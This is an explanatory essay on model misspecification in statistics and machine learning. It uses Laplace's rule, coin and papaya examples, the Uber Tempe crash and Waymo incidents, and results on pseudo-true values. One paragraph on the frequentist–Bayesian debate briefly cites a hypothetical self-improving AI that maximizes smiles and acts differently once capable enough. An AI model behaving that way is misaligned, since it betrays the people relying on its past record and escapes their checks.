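# Model misspecification and the gap between what an algorithm assumes and what its designer knows

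## What an algorithm assumes and what its designer knows

A statistical model or learning algorithm is misspecified when the possibilities it considers don't include the process that produces its data. Statisticians have long known this problem from fitting straight lines to curved data. It arises for every program that learns or makes decisions, because every such program assumes something about its surroundings. A spam filter may assume that next month's mail will look like last month's, but its designer knows that spammers reword their messages once a filter starts to catch them. The designer may also know that the company's own invoices always come from one address, a fact the filter never uses. The filter therefore rules out a change the designer expects, and it also leaves open possibilities the designer could have ruled out.

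### Basic terms

An algorithm's environment is whatever produces its observations and responds to its actions. A standard simple example is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine. In each round, a learner pulls one of several levers and receives a reward, and the environment is the rule that determines the next reward from the history of pulls and rewards. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, assume that the learner knows only that the true environment lies in some set, called the environment class. In one simple class, each lever pays 1 with its own fixed probability and 0 otherwise. This class includes a machine whose left lever pays with probability 0.6 and whose right lever pays with probability 0.4, but not one whose chance of paying falls after each win.

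A hypothesis class is the set of possible environments that an algorithm can represent and choose among. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of someone who wants to predict from a papaya's colour and hardness whether it will be tasty. Experience with other fruit suggests that the tasty ones fill a rectangle in the colour-hardness plane. The hypothesis class is the set of all rectangles in that plane, and the learner picks one that makes the fewest mistakes on the papayas tasted.

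A prior is the set of probabilities an algorithm assigns to its hypotheses before it sees data. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagines an urn with two balls, each white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times. Either both balls are white or only one is, and if the two cases start out equally likely, the chance of white on a third draw is 9/10. If a separate coin toss had decided each ball's colour, the mixed urn would start out twice as likely as the all-white one, and the chance of white on a third draw would be 5/6 after the same two draws.

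A model is well-specified, or realizable, if its hypothesis class contains the true environment. Otherwise it is misspecified, or nonrealizable. The papaya model is well-specified if a rectangle separates the tasty fruit from the rest. If taste also depends on smell, two papayas of the same colour and hardness can taste different, and the model is misspecified.

Regret measures how much worse an algorithm does than the best strategy in a stated comparison set. On the machine just described, always pulling the left lever for 100 rounds earns 60 on average and alternating between the levers earns 50, so alternating has a regret of 10 compared with strategies that stick to one lever. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that for the class of fixed-probability levers, the worst-case regret of any policy over n rounds grows at least in proportion to √n, and some policies achieve that rate. This guarantee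 covers only the environments in the class.

### Two sets of environments

An algorithm's assumptions and its designer's knowledge can be pictured as two overlapping circles. One contains the environments consistent with the assumptions encoded in the algorithm's hypothesis class, prior, objective, training data or architecture. The other contains the environments the designer thinks possible given all their background knowledge, whether or not it was encoded.

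An excluded possibility is an environment that the designer thinks possible but the algorithm rules out. Rats, for example, readily learn to avoid a food that makes them ill, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe experiments in which an electric shock followed the food, and the rats kept eating it even after repeated trials. The rats seem to rule out a link between what they eat and a shock. This assumption is sensible in the wild, where food does not cause shocks, and it keeps them from learning many false associations, but in the experiment it is an error that more trials do not correct. Likewise, any guarantee that comes with an algorithm no longer applies once the environment falls outside the algorithm's assumptions.

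When an algorithm leaves out something its designer knows, it allows for situations that the designer knows will not occur. Its guarantees still hold, but they require more data than necessary. For a finite hypothesis class H that contains the truth, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough to bring the error down to ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose papayas come in ten grades of colour and ten of hardness, and the designer knows that the tasty ones form a rectangle on that grid. There are 3,026 possible rectangles, counting the empty one, and 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label the hundred cells without restriction. For an error of 5% and a confidence of 99%, the bound is 253 tastings if the learner considers only rectangles and 1,479 if it considers every labelling. A designer who left out the rectangle would therefore need nearly six times as many tastings to get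 the same guarantee from this bound. In a bandit problem, the algorithm would pull bad levers more often.

Expanding the set of environments an algorithm allows for to include an excluded possibility usually adds many others, including many that the designer knows are impossible. The true environment may also lie outside both the algorithm's set and the set the designer considers possible. In that case the designer is wrong too, and comparing the two sets will not reveal the error.

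### Laplace's rule of succession

Both gaps appear in one short formula. Laplace reasoned that when nobody knows the probability of an event, it could be anything from zero to one. He gave every value equal weight, updated the weights on what had happened, and averaged. For a coin that has shown h heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip comes out as

∫ pʰ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ dp ÷ ∫ pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ dp = (h + 1)/(n + 2),

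where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is the rule of succession. Its hypothesis class is the set of coins with a fixed bias p and independent flips, and its prior treats all biases as equally likely.

Laplace used the rule of succession to calculate the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow. Taking recorded history to be five thousand years, or 1,826,213 days, he put them at 1,826,214 to one. He then added that the odds are "incomparably greater" for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. The rule is not exactly wrong here, but it treats the sunrise as a coin about which nobody knows anything, and so leaves out the astronomy that its user knows.

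Coin flips illustrate the possibilities that an algorithm's assumptions exclude. If the coin has a fixed bias, the prediction converges to that bias. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the prediction settles at 1/2, which is the closest a fixed-bias model can come, though anyone watching could predict every flip. A third coin gives 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before.

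| Flips so far | Heads so far | Predicted chance of heads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 tails |
| 3 | 1 | 2/5 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 5 | 2/3 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 6/17 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 2/3 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 22/65 | 64 heads |

The prediction never settles. It is exactly 2/3 at the end of every run of heads and approaches 1/3 at the ends of successive runs of tails, so it always favours the wrong outcome when the next run begins. It stays wrong for about a third of that run: 3 flips out of 8, then 5 out of 16, 11 out of 32, and 21 out of 64. These stretches of wrong predictions therefore get longer as more data comes in. A person looking at the sequence sees at once that the runs double in length, but the rule can't detect this because it keeps only h and n, which don't record the order of the flips.

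### Why the gap cannot simply be removed

The no-free-lunch theorems show that misspecification can't be fixed by letting the algorithm consider every environment. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not on each of three mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 rules for predicting each morning from the ones before. Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one. With equal weight on every history, each rule errs half the time on average, including the rule that always predicts the opposite of yesterday.

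The result depends largely on the equal weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this weighting amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future, and that nobody has given a good reason to assume that. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a weaker theorem without it. Their theorem covers any algorithm that learns to sort items into two kinds from m examples, where m is less than half the number of possible items. For some way of labelling the items, the algorithm has at least a 1/7 chance of ending up with an error of 1/8 or more, even though another learner would get that labelling perfectly right. The proof takes a pool of 2m items, of which the algorithm sees at most half. Each labelling that agrees with the algorithm's guess on an unseen item can be paired with one that differs only on that item, and both produce the same training data. Averaged over all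 labellings, the algorithm is therefore wrong on half of the items it has not seen, so it must do at least that badly on at least one labelling.

How much this matters in practice is open to dispute. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue against the common inference that each problem needs its own specialized learner. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data. Real data can be compressed, unlike almost all random data. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels of a range of real datasets far below what random labels would allow. They also rearranged tables of advertising clicks and airline delays into images, and found that networks designed for vision could still learn from them. One flexible learner with a preference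 for simple explanations may therefore work well on many different problems. It might even learn the pattern in the doubling coin's sequence, since a very short program prints it.

This is a good reason not to despair over the theorems. But a preference for simplicity is still an assumption, though a broad and well-supported one, and it does not supply the particular facts a designer knows, such as next week's runway closure. A model that has learned its task well can also fail on unusual or adversarial inputs, which Goldblum and colleagues treat as a separate question.

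A designer can also drop nearly every assumption about the environment and accept a weaker guarantee. Steinhardt's *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* gives the example of a bettor at the races who sees other people's bets before placing his own. Whatever the horses do, he can use a method that will soon do almost as well overall as the best of the other bettors. This guarantee is of little use if none of them knows anything about horses. Lattimore and Szepesvári make the same observation about bandits. If a designer stops assuming that the levers behave steadily but compares the learner only with players who stick to one lever, the assumption of steadiness is now part of the definition of regret. On the doubling coin, a player who always calls heads or always calls tails is right at most about two times in three. A learner could match the better of these two players, and so have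 no regret, while missing the pattern entirely.

So something has to come from outside the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this is less alarming than it sounds, because many standard methods take both data and a model as inputs, and theory can show that such a method does well relative to whatever model it is given. *Formal Learning Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2002), shows how much depends on the list of possibilities. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or the ones we find are green until some unknown date and blue from then on. The rule "predict green until a blue one appears" settles on the truth in every case. With other lists of possibilities, the same run of green emeralds can make it better to predict a switch to blue. No theorem supplies the list, so the designer has to, without being fully equipped to do it.

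Designers do not know everything, and they have never put into words much of what they do know. The papaya taster, for example, has no theory of papayas, only some experience of other fruit. Someone who spots the doubling runs would probably also spot runs of prime length, or the coin spelling out Morse code, but would be unlikely to have listed any of these patterns beforehand. A commenter on *The Trouble with Bayes (draft)* asks for a case in which a logically omniscient reasoner, with all of your implicit knowledge in its prior, would still get the wrong answer. This is a fair challenge to those who criticize Bayesian reasoning in principle, but in practice nobody can supply such a prior. A usable probability model needs a manageable number of parameters, so its designer treats many things as independent that are not.

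A designer who distrusts a model can spread a prior over several models, but this helps only somewhat. As a commenter on *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists* points out, that prior is itself a model that could be wrong, and the designer can't keep adding priors forever. Credal sets, which hold several distributions without weighting them, are a different response. It can also be hard to work out what a prior implies even after writing it down, as Steinhardt observes, so a designer may exclude a possibility without noticing.

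### Misspecification and overfitting

People often confuse misspecification with overfitting, in which a model with too much freedom for the amount of data fits the noise. Both produce bad predictions, but more data cures only overfitting. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt gives the example of a straight line fitted to points on a parabola. Suppose the parabola is y = x² and the data are a large number of noiseless points spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1. The best line has slope 1 and intercept −1/6, and over that range it is never off by more than 1/6. At x = 3 it predicts about 2.8, but the true value is 9. If the points had come from between 1 and 2, the best line would have had slope 3. Both datasets are large and free of noise, but the best line still depends on the range the points came from.

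Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split a learner's error into approximation error and estimation error. The approximation error is the error of the best hypothesis in the class, and it does not depend on the sample size. The estimation error is the additional error that comes from choosing a hypothesis using a finite sample. It shrinks as data accumulate and grows with the size of the class. Excluded possibilities add to the approximation error and unused knowledge adds to the estimation error, so enlarging the class tends to reduce the first and increase the second. The approximation error also includes any randomness that no predictor could remove, so a large value does not by itself prove that the class is wrong.

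One reader of Steinhardt's essay objected that a well-specified model can also fail in new conditions if it has had too little data. That is right, so a single bad prediction is not enough to tell whether the cause is misspecification or too little data. Collecting more data from the same source will usually expose overfitting, because the error falls. But the line fitted to the parabola already has a small, steady error between 0 and 1, so only points from elsewhere on the curve would show that it is misspecified.

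## Listing the assumptions an algorithm makes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. For the next four seconds the software kept changing its classification of her, and none of the paths it predicted for her crossed the car's.

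| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
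| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in emergencies. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

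The software predicted an object's path from its recorded movements and a typical goal for its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally have the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the recorded movements. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians had no goal either unless they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still extrapolate from a pedestrian's speed if it classified her as a pedestrian for long enough, but it never classified this woman as a pedestrian.

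People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross between crosswalks. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and Uber trained operators for such encounters. After the crash, Uber added crossing mid-block to the goals a pedestrian could have, and made the software keep an object's recorded movements when its class changed. Uber then ran a later version of the software on the sensor data from the crash, and reported to the NTSB that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That version also contained other changes, so the test does not isolate the effect of any one assumption. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment contributed.

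### The San Francisco power cut

An algorithm's environment also includes the people who support it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had prepared its robotaxis to treat dark signals as four-way stops. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says this answer "usually happens promptly".

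The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars sat waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The count includes cars held up by traffic as well as those stopped at dark signals, and over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Still, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

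The false assumption was that remote staff could always keep up with the cars' questions. This is reasonable when cars run into difficulties separately, but a power cut gives hundreds of them the same difficulty at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that the staff can answer 100 requests a minute. At 80 requests a minute there is hardly any wait. At 120, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, so after ten minutes a car waits two minutes for an answer, and after half an hour it waits six. The system therefore goes from working to failing abruptly, and success on a smaller scale gives little warning. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the confirmation procedure dated from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller power cuts. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so testing one car at one dark signal would probably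 have found nothing wrong.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to tell the cars that a whole region has lost power. The second change gives the cars information that they lacked on the day but the company's staff had.

### Pairing each assumption with a guarantee

*A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* sets out statistical methods in two lines, one for the assumption and one for the guarantee that follows from it. The papaya taster of the previous section could write:

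- Assumption: the tasty papayas form a rectangle on the grid of colour and hardness, and every papaya, tasted or not, comes independently from the same source.
- Guarantee: after 253 tastings, the error is at most 5% with a probability of at least 99%.

A designer can then ask whether the assumption in the first line could fail in a way they know about. For instance, the shop may change its supplier in winter, and the papayas tasted in summer would then come from a different source. The designer can also ask whether they know anything stronger than the assumption. Perhaps no hard papaya is ever tasty, which would rule out many of the rectangles. The second line shows what depends on the answers. It also helps the designer check the list, because if they rely on a guarantee but can't find the assumption that supports it, the list is incomplete.

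For a system that acts, the list should cover at least its hypothesis class, prior, objective, data, available actions and timing. Here is such a list for the car in Tempe, with the guarantee that would follow from each assumption if it held.

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis class | Every road user takes one of the paths the software can generate | A route that avoids all those paths avoids a collision |
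| Prior | A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane is probably moving along it | Most predictions are right even without recorded movements |
| Objective | Hard braking is worthwhile only if it prevents the collision entirely | The car never brakes hard for a collision it cannot prevent |
| Data | Movements recorded under an old classification say nothing about the new one | A wrong classification does not distort later predictions |
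| Actions | Braking at 0.71 g is enough, or the operator will do more | Automatic braking is never harsher than that |
| Timing | In a real emergency the operator will take over during a one-second delay | A false alarm that clears within a second causes no braking |

There is a sensible reason for each of these. Uber told investigators that it added the one-second delay because false alarms could otherwise set off extreme manoeuvres. But together they left the car able to do almost nothing. A car braking at 0.71 g from 43 mph needs about 27 metres to stop, and the woman was about 22 metres away when the software recognised the emergency. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching 0.71 g would have taken 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 remained before impact. The one-second delay then used up most of that time, and the car covered nearly 19 metres during it.

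The last two rows both depend on an operator who is watching the road. So does Uber's decision to switch off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, which Uber made partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. One false assumption about the operator therefore removed several protections at once, and the software did not even alert the operator when the one-second delay began. A designer who lists assumptions should mark the ones that recur, because safeguards that look independent may fail together.

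Defaults are a good place to look for assumptions that nobody recognized as assumptions. Treating an unknown object as stationary amounts to predicting that it won't move, which is wrong if the object is a person walking across a road. Data the algorithm discards is another good place to look. The Tempe software had several seconds of sensor readings of something moving steadily across the road, but the rule about reclassification kept it from using most of them.

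Objectives are harder to list, because an objective can contain a ranking that only matters in rare situations. Waymo's cars stop for a school bus with flashing lights, and they also try not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include school buses. In autumn 2025 some of them stopped for a bus, computed that they might be in its way, and drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo describes the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall notice filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The rule about priority vehicles already existed, but it caused this behaviour only after an August software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Until then the designers could assume that the two rules would not conflict at a stopped bus. A list of assumptions therefore needs to be rechecked after every change, including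 changes to parts of the software that the assumptions do not mention.

In November 2025, Waymo updated the software in all 3,067 affected cars so that moving out of the way no longer took priority over staying put. A year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, and Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents took place after the update. The regulator has not yet determined their causes, so other assumptions still missing from the list may be responsible.

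The designer's background knowledge is the other half of the comparison, and much of it is outside the engineering team. At Uber, it was in the operators' training. Instructions to human staff are especially useful because every warning in them describes something that somebody expects to happen. If the software cannot represent that event, the designer has found a possibility that the algorithm excludes.

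### Simulating from a prior

A designer can find out what a written prior assumes by generating imaginary data from it and checking whether the data look believable. Statisticians call this prior predictive simulation. Unlike checking a fitted model, it can be done before looking at any real data.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be readmitted within a month, using 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient, coded as +1 or −1. Logistic regression multiplies each fact by a coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the total z into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The designer has no strong views about the coefficients and tries to express this by giving each one an independent normal prior with mean 0 and a large standard deviation of 10.

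To simulate, the designer draws 20 coefficients from the prior, computes the probability for a patient, and repeats this a few thousand times. About 95% of the probabilities are below 5% or above 95%, and nearly 88% are below 0.1% or above 99.9%. They are this extreme because the variances of the terms add up. Each term contributes a variance of 100, whatever the patient's answers are, so z has a variance of 2,000 and a standard deviation of about 44.7. A probability lies between 5% and 95% only if z is between −2.94 and 2.94, a narrow range compared with that standard deviation.

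So a prior that was meant to say "I don't know" in fact says that almost every patient's outcome is practically certain, though it does not say which way. Anyone who works in a hospital knows that this is wrong. Narrowing the prior changes the picture:

| Standard deviation of each coefficient | Simulated probabilities below 5% or above 95% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 95% |
| 1 | 51% |
| 0.34 | 5% |

The right width also depends on the number of predictors, since with only one, a standard deviation of 10 would make 77% of the probabilities this extreme. A prior is therefore hard to judge one coefficient at a time. In the discussion below his blog post *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman also describes the prior's role in terms of predictions. He says a model should fit its data and also make realistic predictions for hypothetical future cases.

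The hospital's prior leaves every coefficient possible, so enough data will correct it. Other priors contain assumptions that no data can correct. Hennig (2020), in *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis*, imagines someone who considers every sequence of 500 ones and 500 zeroes equally likely, and then observes 100 ones in a row, 150 zeroes in a row, and 15 more ones. Most people would bet heavily that the next digit is also a one. Under this prior, however, the probability depends only on how many ones and zeroes remain. With 385 ones and 350 zeroes left, the probability of a one is 385/735, or about 52%. It was slightly higher, at 53%, before the last 15 ones appeared, because more ones remained. As with Laplace's rule and the doubling coin, the prior ignores order, and updating cannot change that.

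Simulation can also expose this assumption. In sequences drawn from Hennig's prior, the longest run is typically about ten, and a run of 100 practically never occurs. But the designer has to notice that long runs are missing, which is unlikely unless they have already thought about runs. Hennig adds that people are often biased when they judge what their own probabilities imply, which is a reason to simulate instead of trusting intuition.

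### Which school of statistics hides its assumptions?

Bayesian methods start from a prior and update it on data. Frequentist methods justify a procedure by how it would perform over data that could have arisen. In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt argues that the frequentist approach is more open, though Bayesians often claim the reverse because anyone can read the prior. He says that a typical frequentist method assumes that at least one model in a stated class is good, and guarantees a limit on its error. The Bayesian equivalent, as he writes it, assumes that the data were generated from the prior, and guarantees that no other method will do better.

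Steinhardt has two complaints about that assumption. The first is that it can be very hard to tell what a prior implies, as the hospital's designer found. The second, more serious complaint is that the assumption is almost never true, yet Bayesian methods often work well, so their success must depend on some other assumption that nobody has stated.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, replied in the comments that Bayesianism is a background theory of knowledge and was never supposed to be a toolbox of algorithms. He thinks that when a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. On this view, someone who proposes a method without stating a prior has left others to find one. But this answers a different question from Steinhardt's, because an explanation that could in principle be found is of little help to a designer who needs to know today what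 an algorithm assumes.

Yudkowsky's other objection is more troubling for Steinhardt. He asks what a frequentist guarantee would imply about a self-improving AI that maximizes smiles. In every case so far it has produced them by making people happy, but it acts differently once it is intelligent enough. Steinhardt's preferred guarantees, like the one for the bettor at the races, are only relative to the best model in the class. If every model in the class learned that smiles go with happiness, they could all fail together and the guarantee would still be true. The assumption that one of the models is good was explicit, but there was no way to check it from past cases.

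Frequentist methods can also contain assumptions that their users overlook. Gelman objects to classical corrections for testing many hypotheses at once because they guard against the case where every true effect is exactly zero, which he considers generally irrelevant. A commenter on his post asks how a frequentist would find the probability that the next crewed flight around the Moon succeeds. Another suggests collecting comparable events, recording their features, and fitting a logistic regression. The first commenter mentions early flights of Apollo, the Space Shuttle and Soyuz as candidates, and says that choosing among them is at least as subjective as choosing a prior. The answer depends on that choice, but the regression formula would not show it.

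Hennig thinks that frequentists and Bayesians make the same mistake when they take their models literally, because frequentist probabilities idealise the world and a prior idealises somebody's beliefs. This seems right, and it makes which school is more honest less important than it looks. Steinhardt has shown that a written prior can be obscure. His critics have shown that a guarantee can be clearly worded and still rest on a class of models, or a set of comparable cases, that nobody has examined.

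Designers can also use Bayesian and frequentist statistics together. Gelman, following the statistician Donald Rubin, treats Bayesian statistics as a way to produce inferences and frequentist statistics as a way to evaluate them, each under its own assumptions. The hospital could use a prior to make its predictions and then work out how often they would be wrong if, say, only three of the 20 facts mattered. That calculation requires a second set of assumptions, about the patients instead of the coefficients, and these belong on the list too.

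## Working out what a wrong assumption does to predictions

A designer who finds an assumption that could be false next needs to know how much harm it would do. Statisticians have worked out much of the answer for predictions. As data accumulate, a learner with a misspecified model usually settles on the hypothesis closest to the truth among those it considers. But "closest" has a technical meaning here, and the closest hypothesis can be a bad one to use.

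### A coin and two wrong hypotheses

Massari and Newton (2020), in *Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models*, describe a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A player, Alice, considers only two possible values for the chance of heads, 45% and 90%. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule after every flip and earns a dollar for each flip she guesses correctly.

Each head is twice as likely if the chance of heads is 90% as it is if the chance is 45%, so it doubles the odds in favour of 90%. Each tail is 5.5 times as likely if the chance is 45%, so it multiplies the odds in favour of 45% by 5.5. Over 100 flips with 70 heads and 30 tails, the odds shift towards 45% by a factor of 5.5³⁰/2⁷⁰, or about 14. Over 500 flips in the same proportion, the factor is nearly 500,000. Alice becomes certain of 45%, guesses tails every time, and is right 30% of the time. If she had believed 90%, she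 would have guessed heads and been right 70% of the time. If she staked a dollar on each flip at even odds, she would lose 40 cents a flip on average instead of winning 40.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence determines which hypothesis wins. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's true probability and the probability the hypothesis gives it, and average this over outcomes as often as they really occur. For a coin with a true chance of heads p and a hypothesis q, it is

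D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. For Alice's coin it is 0.127 for the 45% hypothesis and 0.154 for the 90% hypothesis. The difference, about 0.026, is how far each flip moves the logarithm of her odds towards 45% on average. More generally, lecture notes from Stanford show that the average log-probability a hypothesis gives to the data equals a constant, the same for every hypothesis, minus the hypothesis's divergence from the truth. A learner that favours the hypothesis that makes the data most probable therefore favours the one with the smallest divergence.

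Numerically, 90% is closer to 70% than 45% is, but the divergence ranks 45% as closer. This is because it heavily penalizes a hypothesis that gives low probability to something that happens, and the 90% hypothesis gives tails only a 10% chance. The two hypotheses tie when the true chance of heads is about 71.1%. Alice ends up guessing the wrong side for any coin between 50% and that figure, but the right side for a coin at 72%.

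A hypothesis that gives zero probability to something that happens has an infinite divergence. *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (2025) points out that the earlier convergence results all fail if the prior covers only such hypotheses. If Alice had considered only a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, seeing one head and one tail would have ruled out both, and Bayes' rule would then have required dividing zero by zero.

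### Pseudo-true values

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, studied the common practice of fitting a model by choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. He showed that the estimates converge to a well-defined limit even when the model is wrong, but that this limit may not be the quantity the researcher wants. Econometricians call the limit the pseudo-true value, which is 45% in Alice's case.

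*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) had already examined the Bayesian case. The posterior, meaning the learner's probabilities after seeing the data, concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. But Berk also gave an example in which it never settles down among them. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a simple example of how this can happen. A learner assumes that a coin has either a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, but the coin is fair. The two hypotheses are equally wrong, but each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four and each tail divides them by four. After 100 flips, the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least ten in more than a third of cases, which makes the odds at least a million to one for one of the hypotheses. As the flips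 continue, the majority switches between heads and tails, and the learner becomes just as sure of the other hypothesis.

Near-ties also slow learning down. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, 80% is the better hypothesis, but about one time in ten the first 50 flips don't favour it. If the coin landed heads 80% of the time, this would almost never happen. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a learner that makes decisions over time. The learner's beliefs approach the set of closest hypotheses exponentially fast but may not settle on any one of them.

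The pseudo-true value also depends on where the data come from, as with the line fitted to the parabola y = x². If the model assumes normally distributed errors, the smallest divergence belongs to the line with the smallest average squared error, and that line changes with the range of the data:

| Range of x in the data | Best line | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | y = x − 1/6 | 2.83 |
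| 1 to 2 | y = 3x − 13/6 | 6.83 |
| 0 to 2 | y = 2x − 2/3 | 5.33 |

The slope of the fitted line is always twice the midpoint of the range it was fitted on, so the parabola has no single true slope for the learner to find. The first two lines fit their own data equally well, with a typical error of about 0.075, and the model treats this misfit as noise. When fitted between x = 0 and x = 1, the model gives a 95% chance that y at x = 3 lies within 0.15 of 2.83. The true value is 9, more than 80 of the model's standard deviations away.

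### Wrong answers about uncertainty

A misspecified model can produce a good estimate but the wrong margin of error. Suppose a laboratory weighs an object many times and assumes that the scale's errors have a standard deviation of 1 gram, when the true figure is 2 grams. The average of the readings is still a good estimate of the weight. But the laboratory's 95% interval is only half as wide as it should be, so it contains the true weight only about 67% of the time. Taking more readings doesn't raise that percentage, because the calculated interval and the actual scatter of the average shrink at the same rate.

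Jewson (2026) reviews the general result in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. Under standard conditions, the posterior still approaches a bell curve centred on the pseudo-true value, but its width is calculated as if the model were correct. Jewson considers a wrong model more troublesome than a wrong prior, since the prior's influence fades as data come in and the model's generally does not. For maximum likelihood estimates, White discussed a correction, now widely used and called the sandwich formula, that accounts for how much the data actually scatter. With it, the laboratory would get intervals of the right width. On the parabola, however, the same formula would give a very narrow interval around a slope of 1, because it measures only how precisely the data determine the pseudo-true value and not whether that value is useful.

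Rare errors can also move the pseudo-true value itself. Suppose the object weighs 10 grams and one reading in ten is recorded as 100 because of a typing mistake. A model with normally distributed errors converges on 19 grams, because an estimate near 10 would make the extreme readings almost impossible. The traditional remedy is a distribution that makes extreme readings less surprising, such as Student's t, though Jewson notes that this is sometimes not enough. A newer approach replaces the log-probability with another measure of error. Under squared error, for example, Alice would settle on 90%, because 0.9 is closer to 0.7 than 0.45 is. But doubling the measure of error makes the learner more confident without changing which hypothesis it favors, so the designer has to find a sensible scale.

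### When the pseudo-true value is not the one you want

Suppose a drug company uses two methods to estimate how much weight patients lose on a new drug, and gets 2 kg and 6 kg. Under its model, both methods should give the true effect, so the model is wrong. A value of 4 kg minimizes the total squared error. Should the company act on that value?

Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, study when a Bayesian decision-maker would settle on the pseudo-true value in problems of this general kind. They assume unlimited data, so the only remaining uncertainty comes from the model. Within the class of priors they study, beliefs concentrate on the pseudo-true value if the decision-maker takes the model's errors to be as small as the data permit, however badly the model fails. Small changes to the prior can prevent this. In the example, taking the errors to be as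 small as possible would mean assuming that one method is 2 kg too low and the other 2 kg too high. But the disagreement between the methods sets only a minimum size for the errors, and they may be larger. If both methods drew on unusually motivated patients, the true effect could be 1 kg.

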